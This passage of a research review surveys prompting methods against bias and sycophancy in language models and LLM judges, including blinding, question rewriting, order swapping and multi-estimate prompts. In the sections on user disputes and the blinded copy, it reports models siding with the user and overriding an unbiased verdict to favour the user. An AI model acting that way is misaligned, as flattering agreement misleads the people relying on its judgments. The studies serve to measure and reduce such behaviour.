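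The gains and losses are clearer for an earlier method, because its test included prompts without the biasing text. Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, had Llama 2 70B extract the unbiased part of a prompt and then answer from that text alone. They tested it on trivia questions with a tentative user opinion added. Accuracy was 62.8% with the opinion, 80.3% after the rewrite and 82.0% on the original questions without the opinion, so the rewrite recovered about nine tenths of the lost accuracy.

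When the user suggested the right answer, the original prompt did better than the clean one, and the rewrite lost that advantage. Weston and Sukhbaatar propose a variant that keeps the original text alongside the rewrite in case the model has deleted something important, but they note that the irrelevant material could then still affect the answer.

Long conversations are harder to rewrite. *BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) tested self-help on social bias in seven models, most with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average percentage of unbiased responses, recalculated from the results for each model.

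| Test | Original prompt | Warning | Self-help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions | 53.7 | 62.8 | 85.2 |
| Five-turn dialogues | 71.4 | 92.3 | 76.3 |

Self-help was much better than the warning on short questions and much worse on dialogues. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of rewriting a long context coherently. Some rewrites changed the meaning of the request, and 3.81% of the responses no longer matched the original query. The short questions deliberately gave too little information to answer them, so the test couldn't show whether rewriting deletes useful evidence.

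### Turning a statement into a question

If the biasing cue is the user's own opinion, a rewrite can turn the statement into a question. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested this in *Ask Don't Tell* with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For example, "I believe couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds" becomes "Do couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds?" LLM judges scored the answers for excessive agreement, flattery and similar behaviour.

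The researchers compared two versions. In the one-step version, the model wrote the question and answered it in the same context. In the two-step version, one call wrote the question and passed it to another call, which never received the statement. They estimated sycophancy on a log-odds scale, where lower is better:

| Method | Estimated sycophancy |
|---|---|
| No mitigation | 1.13 |
| Instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
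| Question, one step | 0.16 |
| Question, two steps | −0.55 |

Both versions did better than the instruction, and the two-step version did best. This suggests that the statement still had some influence when it remained in the context. Another rewrite, which kept the opinion in the prompt but changed "I believe" to "the user believes", helped less than the instruction.

These scores measure tone and agreement, not accuracy, because the questions had no single correct answer. It is also hard to agree too much with someone who has expressed no view. Dubois and colleagues warn that automatic rewriting may subtly change what the user meant, especially in conversations about health. Someone who writes "I'm convinced I should stop taking my medication" may need a reply to the conviction as well as to the question. Users who rewrite their own questions avoid this risk and don't need an extra model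 call.

### How far an answer is from a blinded one

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GPT-4.1 with the biasing cue left in the context. Their first experiment concerns social bias, but the same method can measure the effect of any cue that a tester can remove.

It has 65 scenarios, each asking for a yes/no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. "Yes" always favours the person. Each scenario is written for every combination of two genders and four races, which gives 520 versions. Another 65 prompts use "they" and mention neither race nor gender, and their answers are the blinded answers.

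The scenarios come from an older dataset in which a language model had written each version separately, and the wording differed between groups. For example, a 60-year-old military recruit was "young" in some versions and "elderly" in others, depending on race and gender. Christian and Mazor replaced the texts with fixed templates, so only race, gender and the grammar that depends on them changed.

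They measured each answer in logits, a scale based on the odds of "yes":

preference for yes = ln(probability of "yes" ÷ probability of "no")

A value of 0 means the two answers are equally likely, and each additional logit multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 2.7. The table shows the average distance between the answer with race and gender in the prompt and the blinded answer to the same scenario.

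| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| "Do not discriminate" | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| "Ignore" race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| What would you decide if you didn't know? | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Redacted version added in context | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The distances measure how much a preference changed, not how many decisions changed. A shift of 1.34 logits would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 79%, and a shift of 3.85 would raise it to 98%. But a 3.85-logit shift in the other direction would lower a 99.99% chance only to 99.5%.

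Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones. Asking the model what it would say if it didn't know someone's race and gender moved them furthest, even though this instruction describes the blinded answer most directly. To follow it, the model has to predict how it would respond to a different prompt, which it does badly.

For the last row, the user asked for a version of the scenario without race and gender, and the researchers inserted a correct redaction as the model's reply. The user then told the model to imagine it had never seen the original and to consider only the redacted scenario. Even with the correct redaction in the conversation, the answers were much further from the blinded ones than with no instruction.

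### Why group gaps can shrink while the distance grows

The plain instructions reduced some differences between groups, but both models still favoured Black people, and Qwen still favoured women. With the redacted version in context, neither race nor gender had a statistically significant effect in either model.

The gap between groups and the distance from the blinded answer measure different things. Suppose a model's blinded preference is 0 logits, and without a debiasing instruction it gives a man 1 and a woman 2. The gap is 1 and the average distance is 1.5. If an instruction raises both to 4, the gap disappears but the distance grows to 4. The model is then much more favourable to both people than it would have been without knowing their race or gender.

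In the experiment, both models were more likely to say "yes" when told to ignore race and gender than when blinded to them. Mentioning race and gender may have made a favourable answer seem safer, though the experiment didn't test this. For Qwen, the researchers also changed the opening words of the reply to match some of the instructions, which may have affected the answers.

Averages can also hide opposite biases in different scenarios, even though a scholarship applicant gains nothing from an opposite bias in a loan decision. In one scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured men by an average of 0.67 logits. When asked what it would decide if it didn't know the applicant's race and gender, it favoured women by 1.95. Qwen changed in the other direction, from favouring women by 0.22 logits to favouring men by 1.19 when told not to discriminate.

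When decisions are independent, as with loans, a general shift towards "yes" changes who gets a loan, even if the gap disappears. But all the methods are compared with the same set of blinded answers, as in the debiasing test in *CogBias*, so the distance from those answers also includes any effect of the instruction's wording. That distance is therefore a good test of whether a method reproduces the blinded decision, but weaker evidence that the instruction made the model use race or gender more.

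### Letting the model ask a blinded copy

Christian and Mazor also gave both models a tool that sends any prompt they write to a blinded copy and returns its answer. To use it well, a model has to call it when blinding would help, write a complete prompt without the cue, and follow the answer.

The models rarely used the tool. With no debiasing instruction, Qwen almost never used it and GPT-4.1 used it 3% of the time. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used it 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 24%. When asked what they would decide if they didn't know either, Qwen used it 8% of the time and GPT-4.1 35%. The instruction "Do not discriminate" had almost no effect on tool use, perhaps because it doesn't suggest that the model should do without any information.

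The prompts the models wrote were often flawed. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender outright, but when told to ignore them, it left gendered pronouns in 33% of its calls. Qwen left them in 78%. Some calls described the case but omitted the question, even though the copy could not see the earlier conversation.

The researchers therefore wrote the redacted prompts themselves and gave the model the copy's answer. They calculated the final probability of "yes" from two possibilities:

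P(yes) = P(copy says yes) × P(model says yes after a yes) + P(copy says no) × P(model says yes after a no)

In an invented example, the copy outputs "yes" 70% of the time. The model keeps a "yes" 98% of the time and changes a "no" to "yes" 5% of the time. The final probability of "yes" is 0.70 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.05, or 70.1%, almost the same as the copy's 70%.

Both models mostly deferred to the copy in the experiment too. With each of the three instructions, their answers were closer to the blinded ones than without any instruction, and no group had a significant advantage or disadvantage. This is strong evidence that a correct blinded answer helps. It is weaker evidence of how well these models would do on their own, because the researchers had already worked out when to blind and what to remove.

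### When the user is part of the dispute

In the second experiment, the cue was which side of a dispute the user was on. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes about issues such as overhanging trees, inheritance and child custody, with an account from each party. Every prompt contained both accounts, and the model had to answer "You" or "Them". For each dispute, only the order of the accounts and the labels "my side" and "their side" changed.

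The bias score is the model's support for one party when that party is the user, minus its support for the same party when it is the opponent. If the facts favour the party by m logits and the model leans towards the user by g, the score is:

(m + g) − (m − g) = 2g

The facts cancel out, so the test works even when nobody knows who is right. The average score was 16.10 logits for Qwen and 9.34 for GPT-4.1. The lean towards the user is half the score, or about 8 and 4.7 logits. Qwen leaned towards the user in all 60 disputes, while GPT-4.1 leaned against the user in a minority of them. Part of the measured lean could be a preference for the word "You" over "Them", because the test never changed which word meant the user.

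Instructions again worked poorly. Qwen's score stayed above 11 with each of three instructions: not to be sycophantic, to ignore which party was the user, and to answer as if it didn't know which party was the user. The last two lowered GPT-4.1's score but left a significant bias. Instructing GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic moved its score to −5.94, a clear bias against the user.

For the blinded version, the researchers replaced "my side" and "their side" with labels such as "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side". The copy received all the facts except which person was asking. The models were even worse at setting this up themselves than in the first experiment. Qwen almost never called the tool. GPT-4.1 called it in roughly 20 to 70% of cases, depending on the instruction, but often left out information the copy needed.

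When the researchers supplied the blinded answer, sycophancy fell well below its level under any instruction alone, but it didn't disappear. The models accepted the copy's verdict more often when it favoured the user:

| Copy's verdict | Qwen2.5-7B followed it | GPT-4.1 followed it |
|---|---|---|
| For the user | 94% | 83% |
| Against the user | 89% | 76% |

The paper also gives an overall rate of 85% for Qwen, but an overall rate has to lie between these two figures, so at least one of the three numbers is wrong.

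Christian and Mazor interpret the overrides as knowing sycophancy, since the model had seen an unbiased verdict and sided with the user anyway. But the labels were still in its context and could have influenced the second decision as they did the first, without anything like intent. Either way, a user who wants the blinded verdict should take it directly from the copy rather than let a model that has seen the cue revise it. One advantage of letting the first model make the final decision is that a record of both answers shows when it overrode the copy.

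### What withholding can't fix

A redacted prompt may still reveal the information that was removed. Christian and Mazor avoided most of this problem by stating race and gender explicitly and leaving out names, but a real CV may suggest both through names, schools and clubs. For example, if a CV mentions a women's college, a model can still infer that the applicant is probably a woman after the word "female" is deleted.

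Writing style can also reveal which model wrote an answer. LLM judges tend to prefer their own answers, and Mahbub and Feng report in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* that leading models can recognise their own writing even without a label. Replacing a few words with synonyms reduced this preference, but paraphrasing the answers to remove all stylistic clues could reverse the effect.

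Some information is both biasing and relevant. Christian and Mazor left age out of their experiment because they couldn't separate unfair discrimination from legitimate or legally required distinctions, such as age limits for joining the army. They also note that fairness sometimes requires knowing a fact. A blinded copy can't judge whether a fact is relevant when that fact has been removed from its prompt. But comparing its answer with one based on the full information shows how much the fact changes the answer, and the user can then decide whether it should.

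Other cues, such as the order of options or the style of an essay, can't be separated from the question. In BiasBuster's anchoring test, the cue was the model's own earlier admissions decisions. Echterhoff and colleagues couldn't remove it by rewriting the prompt, so they showed the model all the students and decisions together and asked it to change any that might be biased. GPT-4 changed 17.5% of its decisions and Llama 2 13B changed 52%, which looks more like inconsistency than careful correction. A user could instead judge each student in a new session, but the model then couldn't make legitimate comparisons between them.

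The amount of extra computation depends on how the cue is removed. Self-help needs an extra call for every prompt, and rewriting a long document takes many tokens. The loop can need several times as many calls. But if the cue always appears in the same place, ordinary software can delete it before the prompt reaches the model. For example, a company can remove earlier scores from its LLM judge's template, which requires no extra call and slightly shortens the prompt.

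## Showing both sides and asking for several estimates

Two options in a prompt have to appear in some order, but a user can ask twice, once in each order. A preference for the first position then favours a different option in each call, so combining the answers can cancel it. Repeating the question in the same form doesn't cancel the preference, because it favours the same option each time.

### Asking in both orders

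In an invented example, an LLM judge compares essays X and Y on a scale from −5 (the second essay is much better) to +5 (the first is much better). With X first, its score is its preference for X, q, plus its preference for the first position, b. When the essays swap places, q changes sign but b does not. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) uses this to separate the two:

q = (score with X first − score with Y first) ÷ 2

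b = (score with X first + score with Y first) ÷ 2

| Case | True q | True b | Score, X first | Score, Y first | Winners | Calculated q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear difference | 3 | 1 | 4 | −2 | X, X | 3 |
| Close essays | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | X, Y | 1 |
| Very strong position bias | 1 | 6 | 5 (capped) | 5 | X, Y | 0 |

Under the usual rule, which *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) applies to verdicts from GPT-5.1, an answer wins only if the judge picks it in both orders. Otherwise the result is a tie. X therefore wins only in the first case, where the difference in quality is larger than the position bias. In the other two cases, swapping stops position from deciding the winner but doesn't show which essay the judge prefers.

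Scores contain more information than verdicts. In the second case, half the difference between the scores recovers the judge's slight preference for X. This works only if the position bias is the same in both orders and neither score reaches the end of the scale. In the third case, the cap on scores hides the preference completely.

LLM judges often change their verdicts. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged 25.3% of 1,120 answer pairs inconsistently, compared with 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B.

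When swapping the order of two answers changes a judge's verdict, the cause can be random variation rather than position bias. A judge that tossed a coin would pick the first position in both orders on about a quarter of pairs, and the second position in both orders on another quarter. A systematic bias would make one of these outcomes more common than the other. In a test on summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second position in both orders on 794 pairs and the first position in both orders on only one. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the counts were 68 and 38, so random variation could explain more of its reversals.

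Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, measured both kinds of reversal in four judges. The judges compared pairs of summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, with the article placed either before or after the two summaries. The table shows the percentage of 1,200 pairs with each outcome when the judge had to choose a winner.

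| Judge | Article's place | First position twice | Second position twice | Same summary twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Before | 52 | 1 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | After | 7 | 26 | 67 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Before | 11 | 17 | 72 |
| GPT-4o-mini | After | 10 | 36 | 54 |
| GPT-5-mini | Before | 15 | 12 | 73 |
| GPT-5-mini | After | 8 | 40 | 51 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Before | 19 | 6 | 75 |
| gpt-oss-120B | After | 11 | 12 | 76 |

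In seven of the eight rows, the judge favoured the summary next to the article, so moving the article could reverse the bias. A warning against favouring the first option would therefore target the wrong option in some layouts, but swapping the summaries works even when the direction of the bias is unknown.

When a judge picks the same winner in both orders, its choices also seem to be more than random. Zarei and colleagues looked at groups of three summaries in which a judge picked a consistent winner for every pair. Random winners would form a circle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) in a quarter of such groups, but the judges' choices did so in at most 1.7%. This doesn't prove that the judges were right, because the study had no human ratings.

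Swapping the order of the summaries also doesn't remove other biases, such as a preference for longer summaries, since it doesn't change their length. Before Zarei and colleagues controlled for length, the longer summary won about 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. After they made the summaries nearly equal in length, the longer one won about 57%.

### Letting the judge call a tie

Allowing the judge to answer "equal" on its own made judges less consistent in six of the eight combinations of judge and layout, though it might have helped if position decides close comparisons. With the article first, GPT-5-mini chose the same position in both orders less often, but on 26.4% of pairs it answered "equal" in one order and picked a winner in the other, so its total disagreement between orders rose from 27.1% to 39.2%.

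Adding an "equal" option raised DeepSeek-V3.1's disagreement from 53.2% to 69.8%, even though the model chose "equal" on only one of 1,200 pairs with the article first, so the option changed its other choices.

The best results came when the judge considered consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency separately, wrote an analysis of the summaries for each criterion, and could then call a tie. Disagreement was 44 to 65% lower than with the same four criteria but no analysis or tie option. That baseline favors the full procedure, because judging by criteria often increased disagreement. Compared with a simple forced choice of the better summary, the full procedure reduced disagreement in seven of eight combinations, but raised it from 28.0% to 36.0% for GPT-4o-mini with the article first.

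Much of the new consistency came from ties. The judges called a tie in both orders on 51 to 67% of comparisons and picked the same winner in both on only 9 to 29%. With a simple forced choice, they had picked the same winner on 47 to 76%. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since two summaries can be equally fluent while one is better overall. But someone who has to choose between two systems may be left with few comparisons that have a clear winner.

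### DeFrame and the opposite framing

A question can also be framed in opposite ways, and a prompt can show the model both versions. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) does this to reduce social bias that changes with the framing. In one of its examples, only Barbara and Richard stay behind after a party. Qwen2.5-3B answered "Richard" when asked who was acting calmly and reasonably, but when asked who was acting irrationally, it correctly answered that it was impossible to tell.

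DeFrame takes four calls:

1. The model answers the original question.
2. It rewrites the question with the opposite framing, for instance by replacing "calm and reasonably" with "irrationally".
3. It reads both versions and writes a guideline for answering them consistently and without stereotypes.
4. It checks its first answer against the guideline and revises it if necessary.

Lim and colleagues measure the framing gap as the bias under positive framing minus the bias under negative framing. They tested eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, DeFrame reduced the average bias by 93% and the framing gap by 92%.

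Every question in the test lacked the information needed to answer it, so "unknown" was always correct. The prompt in step 3 recommends "cannot determine" when evidence is insufficient, and a model that always gave that answer would score perfectly.

The opposite framing also contributed only a small part of the improvement. Lim and colleagues added the steps one at a time for four models and three kinds of stereotype. Across those twelve results, the average size of the framing gap fell from 11.0 points to 3.3 when the model reviewed its answer for bias. Adding a guideline based on the original question lowered it to 1.8, and adding the opposite framing lowered it to 0.9.

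A second test measured how often the models gave harmful replies to loaded questions about groups. This table compares DeFrame with some of the other prompting methods, using averages recalculated from the eight models' results:

| Method | Calls | Harmful replies (%) | Framing gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 1 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| Instruction to treat groups equally | 1 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
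| Explanation before the answer | 2 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Request to remove bias from the first answer | 2 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Implications of the answer, then revision | 3 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| DeFrame | 4 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

DeFrame did best, though the three-call method came close. A single instruction gave about half of DeFrame's reduction in both columns with a quarter of the calls.

The results were less consistent on yes/no decisions, such as whether to approve an insurance claim. For decisions about women compared with men, the framing gap shrank in five models and grew in three. The average size of the gap fell by more than half, but most of that drop came from Qwen2.5-7B. Without that model, it fell only from 0.080 to 0.070 on a log-odds scale.

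Some of the pairs were also not equivalent. One rewrite about a security clearance changed the applicant's "good character references" to "poor" ones, which is a reason to decide differently. Another pair matched a question about why males are so logical with one about why females are so emotional. Different answers to such pairs aren't purely a framing effect, so a user who lets a model write the opposite version should check that the facts haven't changed.

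### Why five estimates in one reply are not independent

Averaging several estimates can improve a person's accuracy, particularly when time passes between them. By the same reasoning, asking a model for several estimates at once might improve its accuracy. Jhang (2026) tested this in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, using GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash at low and high reasoning settings, gpt-oss-120B and Qwen3-8B.

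One prompt described Tomasz, a keen hiker who records the birds he sees, and asked how likely it was that he drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. Asked for one number, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2%. Asked in a new session for five estimates with weights that sum to 1, it gave:

| Estimate | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

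The weighted average is 1.925%, almost the same as the single answer. The model wrote the later numbers with the earlier ones in its context window, so it could simply spread them around a value it already favoured. If n estimates each have variance s² and every pair has correlation r, their plain average has this variance:

variance of the average = s² × [r + (1 − r) ÷ n]

Averaging five independent estimates would reduce the standard deviation by 55%. With a hypothetical correlation of 0.8 between each pair of estimates, the reduction would be only 8%.

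Collecting estimates independently wouldn't remove a bias they share. If an anchor raises every estimate by 10, it also raises their average by 10. Averaging five separate calls would reduce random variation but leave that shift in place, whereas swapping the order of two options between calls reverses the order bias, so averaging can offset it.

### What the preregistered tests found

Jhang published the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the main data. The five experiments covered anchoring, hindsight, base rates, conjunctions, and status quo labels and defaults. Of the 45 planned tests, 12 were statistically significant, and 11 remained so under worst-case assumptions about missing answers.

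Only 21 of the 45 tests compared five estimates with one, and five of those were confirmed, all in the hindsight experiment. Three of these showed a smaller bias or error with five estimates, and two showed a larger error. The other six of the 11 confirmed results concerned the ignore instruction or whether the model judged related statements together.

### Anchoring in recent models

The anchoring experiment used 50 factual questions, 30 of them from SynAnchors. The high anchor was 1.5 times the true value, and the low anchor the true value divided by 1.5. The prompt attributed the same numbers either to an unrelated random-number generator or to a "reliable reference source". Jhang calculated the anchoring index from logarithms so that doubling and halving an estimate count equally.

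| Model | Random number, one estimate | Random number, five | Reliable source, one estimate | Reliable source, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 | −0.04 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.04 | 0.20 | −0.02 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 | 0.34 | −0.37 | 0.60 |

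The four commercial configurations barely responded to random numbers, so asking for five estimates had almost no anchoring to remove. GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 did respond to the supposedly reliable source. GPT-6.1 Sol's index of 0.43 means that its estimates were typically about 42% higher with the high anchor than with the low one. Asking for five estimates didn't reduce this effect, though following a source described as reliable is at least partly reasonable.

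These models also recalled many of the answers. In a pilot, GPT-6.1 Sol recalled the answer in 80% of its unanchored estimates, compared with 15% for Qwen3-8B. The low indices may therefore not carry over to harder questions.

Qwen3-8B's fall from 0.95 to 0.34 is large but uncertain, because the 95% interval for the change runs from −1.99 to +0.77. The results for gpt-oss-120B with one estimate are similarly uncertain.

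### Hindsight and the ignore instruction

The hindsight experiment is the most direct test in Jhang's study of telling recent models to ignore something. It used 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes, and asked about each outcome in four ways:

- Foresight: the model estimated how likely the outcome was without knowing what happened.
- Hindsight with an ignore instruction: the model learned that the outcome had occurred, but had to set it aside and predict from the situation alone.
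- Hindsight without the instruction: the model learned the outcome and received the same retrospective question, but nothing told it to set the outcome aside.
- Confirmation: the model learned the outcome and then received the original foresight question, to which the right answer was now 100%.

The first three columns below show how far the hindsight estimates were from the foresight estimates, in percentage points. The first column is the sum of two differences that Jhang reports separately. The last two columns show how far the confirmation answers fell short of 100%.

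| Model | No ignore instruction | Ignore instruction | Ignore instruction, five estimates | Confirmation error, one estimate | Confirmation error, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +46.0 | −2.3 | −2.7 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.8 | −3.2 | −1.4 | 24.9 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | +9.0 | −1.9 | −0.3 | 6.2 | 8.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | −3.1 | −4.0 | +0.5 | 24.3 | 25.7 |
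| gpt-oss-120B | +49.6 | 0.0 | +6.2 | 7.2 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +46.4 | −7.8 | −2.0 | 6.0 | 25.1 |

Without the ignore instruction, knowing the outcome raised three models' estimates by 46 to 50 points. With it, the average for gpt-oss-120B matched foresight, while GPT-6.1 Sol's was slightly too low and Qwen3-8B's was about 8 points too low. Jhang had planned to formally test the difference the instruction made only for Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini Flash at high reasoning, where it was 3.9 and 0.9 points. The larger differences are descriptive, but their margins of error are only about 3 to 5 points.

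The instruction may have clarified the question more than it corrected a bias. A model told that something happened can reasonably call it almost certain unless the prompt specifies the earlier probability. Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini Flash at high reasoning seem to have leaned towards the earlier probability anyway. Leaving out the instruction had little effect on them, but they also fell about 25 points short of 100% on the confirmation question, where they should have taken the outcome into account.

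An average near zero can also result from errors in opposite directions that cancel out. Christian and Mazor found that instructions to ignore information moved answers further from blinded ones. They measured absolute distances, which don't cancel out, so both findings can be true.

Asking for five estimates brought the average closer to foresight for Sonnet 5.5 and for Gemini Flash at high reasoning, and both changes were confirmed. For gpt-oss-120B, it introduced a shift of about 6 points that did not occur with a single estimate.

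On the confirmation question, asking for five estimates lowered Sonnet 5.5's error by 4.2 points but raised GPT-6.1 Sol's by 0.9 and gpt-oss-120B's by 10.7. The increase for gpt-oss-120B was the only confirmed result in the study that clearly exceeded 5 points, which Jhang had set as the smallest difference of interest. One likely reason for the increases is that when the right answer is 100%, a model that varies its estimates can only vary them downwards. For example, equally weighted answers of 100, 95, 90, 80 and 60 average 85.

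### Base rates, conjunctions and defaults

The base-rate questions gave the frequency of a condition and the accuracy of a test, and the models estimated the probability that someone with a positive result had the condition. With one estimate, every model was within about 0.02 points of the correct answer on average, so asking for five could hardly improve accuracy. Asking for five increased the error by about 1.0 point for Sonnet 5.5 and 0.6 for Qwen3-8B.

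The conjunction questions tested the rule that a combination can't be more likely than either of its parts. For example, Tomasz can't be more likely to be a truck driver *and* a birdwatcher than to be a truck driver. When the models judged such statements in separate calls, Qwen3-8B rated the combination an average of 13.0 points higher than the less likely part, and gpt-oss-120B rated it 9.6 points higher. When they judged all the statements in one reply, they rated the combination an average of 2.8 and 7.8 points lower than the less likely part, respectively, which is consistent with the rule. Putting related judgments side by side seems to have helped, but asking for five estimates of each had no confirmed effect. The commercial models showed almost no average excess even in separate calls.

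In the last experiment, the models estimated how likely one of two everyday options was to be better for someone. Calling an option the status quo or the default had no confirmed effect when the prompt said the label was random. Advice from an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances moved the estimates by 50 to 72 points. Asking for five estimates cut this effect from 50 to 27 points for gpt-oss-120B and from 64 to 36 for Qwen3-8B. Because the advice was relevant evidence, this reduction isn't debiasing.

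### The effect of asking for weights

Jhang then ran a second preregistered comparison on Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 26B, Nemotron 3.5 Super 120B and Spark X2.6. It included base-rate problems and pairs of questions that gave the same facts, once in positive terms and once in negative terms. The table shows average errors and the gap between the two framings, in percentage points.

| Prompt | Base-rate error | Framing-question error | Framing gap |
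|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 | 9.22 |
| Written arithmetic, then one estimate | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates, no weights | 7.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 | 4.04 |

Asking for weights raised the three measures by 2.75, 2.05 and 3.88 points. When Jhang ignored the weights in those replies and averaged the estimates equally, the results changed by less than 0.07 points, so the request must have changed the estimates the models wrote. The experiment doesn't show why.

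On the framing questions, asking for several weighted estimates still gave a lower error than asking for one, largely because Gemma's error fell by 31.5 points. On the base-rate problems, it doubled the error. Asking the model to write out the arithmetic removed the framing error completely and worked better on the base-rate problems than either version with several estimates. It also left only one final number to read.

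## Which biases, models and tasks respond to prompting

Most of the studies so far tested a few prompts on one kind of cue. When a prompt works in one study and fails in another, the difference could come from the bias, the model, the task or the wording. A few studies vary one of these factors while holding the others roughly constant.

### Four families of bias

*CogBias* covers the widest range of biases. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, three older models that do not reason at length before answering. They sorted biases into four families and, for each, chose an existing benchmark and wrote a debiasing prompt. The changes below are in percentage points, and positive numbers are improvements.

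| Family | Typical question | What the debiasing prompt added | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | How likely is a project to succeed, given that a rival's project did? | Think carefully and use only objective facts and expected outcomes | Agreement with the answer given without the cue | −4.4 |
| Information processing | Which of two AI answers is better? | Judge content only, because the order is random and irrelevant | Accuracy | −1.1 |
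| Information processing | The same | The same | Position independence | −0.9 |
| Social | Who was the rude guest, when the story doesn't tell? | Avoid stereotypes and say "Unknown" if unsure | Share of "cannot be determined" answers | +5.9 |
| Response | Will living standards get better, stay the same or get worse? | The options are in random order | Position independence | +40.5 |

Huang and colleagues calculate these changes by subtracting the score for a "biased" prompt from the score for a "neutral" one. In their printed examples, the biased prompt is the ordinary question with its cue, and the neutral prompt is the same question with a debiasing instruction. They also wrote prompts that encourage each bias, but used those only to study and steer the models' internal activations. The table therefore compares a debiasing prompt with the question a user would normally send, so a large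 gain does not merely undo a bias that the researchers had induced.

Even so, it isn't clear that the instruction caused either gain. For response biases, the debiased version also shuffled the answer options. In the example about living standards, the optimistic answer originally comes first, so an optimistic model appears to prefer the first position. Shuffling separates optimism from position even if the model ignores the instruction.

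The information-processing test provides a check on this because the researchers presented every pair in both orders, with and without the instruction. Telling the models that order was irrelevant changed almost nothing, although position had determined between 30% and 66% of their choices. This test had only 100 items and used a different task, but it suggests that shuffling produced most of the 40.5 points.

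The social prompt also included an instruction to answer "Unknown" if unsure, which was the correct answer to every ambiguous question. A model could therefore improve its score by following this hint, without relying any less on stereotypes.

Huang and colleagues conclude that biases fall into two groups: social and response biases, which prompting can reduce, and judgment and information-processing biases, which are hard to reduce by prompting. They recommend prompting for social and response biases as effective and free. They also found that judgment and information-processing biases needed stronger activation steering. But steering in random directions reduced bias about as much as steering in learned directions, with no significant difference in any of eight comparisons. The steering results therefore give little independent support for the two groups.

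### Why the judgment scores fell

The judgment family contains 30 biases, with 100 pairs of prompts for each. These are the five largest gains and the five largest losses, averaged over the three models:

| Bias | Change | Agreement without the instruction | Agreement with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illusion of control | +7.7 | 16.5% | 24.2% |
| In-group bias | +7.0 | 44.7% | 51.7% |
| Framing | +6.6 | 17.7% | 24.3% |
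| Risk compensation | +5.8 | 35.6% | 41.4% |
| Fundamental attribution error | +4.5 | 55.5% | 60.1% |
| Negativity bias | −11.6 | 30.8% | 19.2% |
| Halo effect | −13.4 | 57.9% | 44.6% |
| Mental accounting | −16.6 | 33.4% | 16.8% |
| Disposition effect | −19.6 | 82.4% | 62.8% |
| Hyperbolic discounting | −21.0 | 42.8% | 21.8% |

The five gains may be mostly noise. If the 300 answers behind each figure were independent, the gains would be 1.1 to 2.4 standard errors from zero, which is about what the best five of 30 results would show if the instruction did nothing. The five losses are 3.3 to 5.6 standard errors from zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation for them. The calculation is rough because the three models answered the same questions.

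Huang and colleagues suggest that the instruction interferes with rules of thumb that usually give good answers, and they point to the losses on questions about time and money. Hyperbolic discounting, for example, is an excessive preference for rewards that come soon, but taking money now is often sensible. They did not test this explanation, and it fits only three of the five losses well. The other two, the halo effect (letting one good quality influence the judgment of other qualities) and negativity bias, are not specifically about time or money.

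The measure can't test the explanation either. If the instruction suppressed useful heuristics, it should have made the models' answers worse by some outside standard, but the scores only compare those answers with the models' earlier ones.

In an invented example, a model rates its preference for an early payment at 60%, with or without the cue. The instruction to consider expected outcomes lowers both ratings to 30%. The cue has no effect with or without the instruction, and 30% may be the better answer. Yet agreement falls from 100% to zero, because it is measured against the original 60%.

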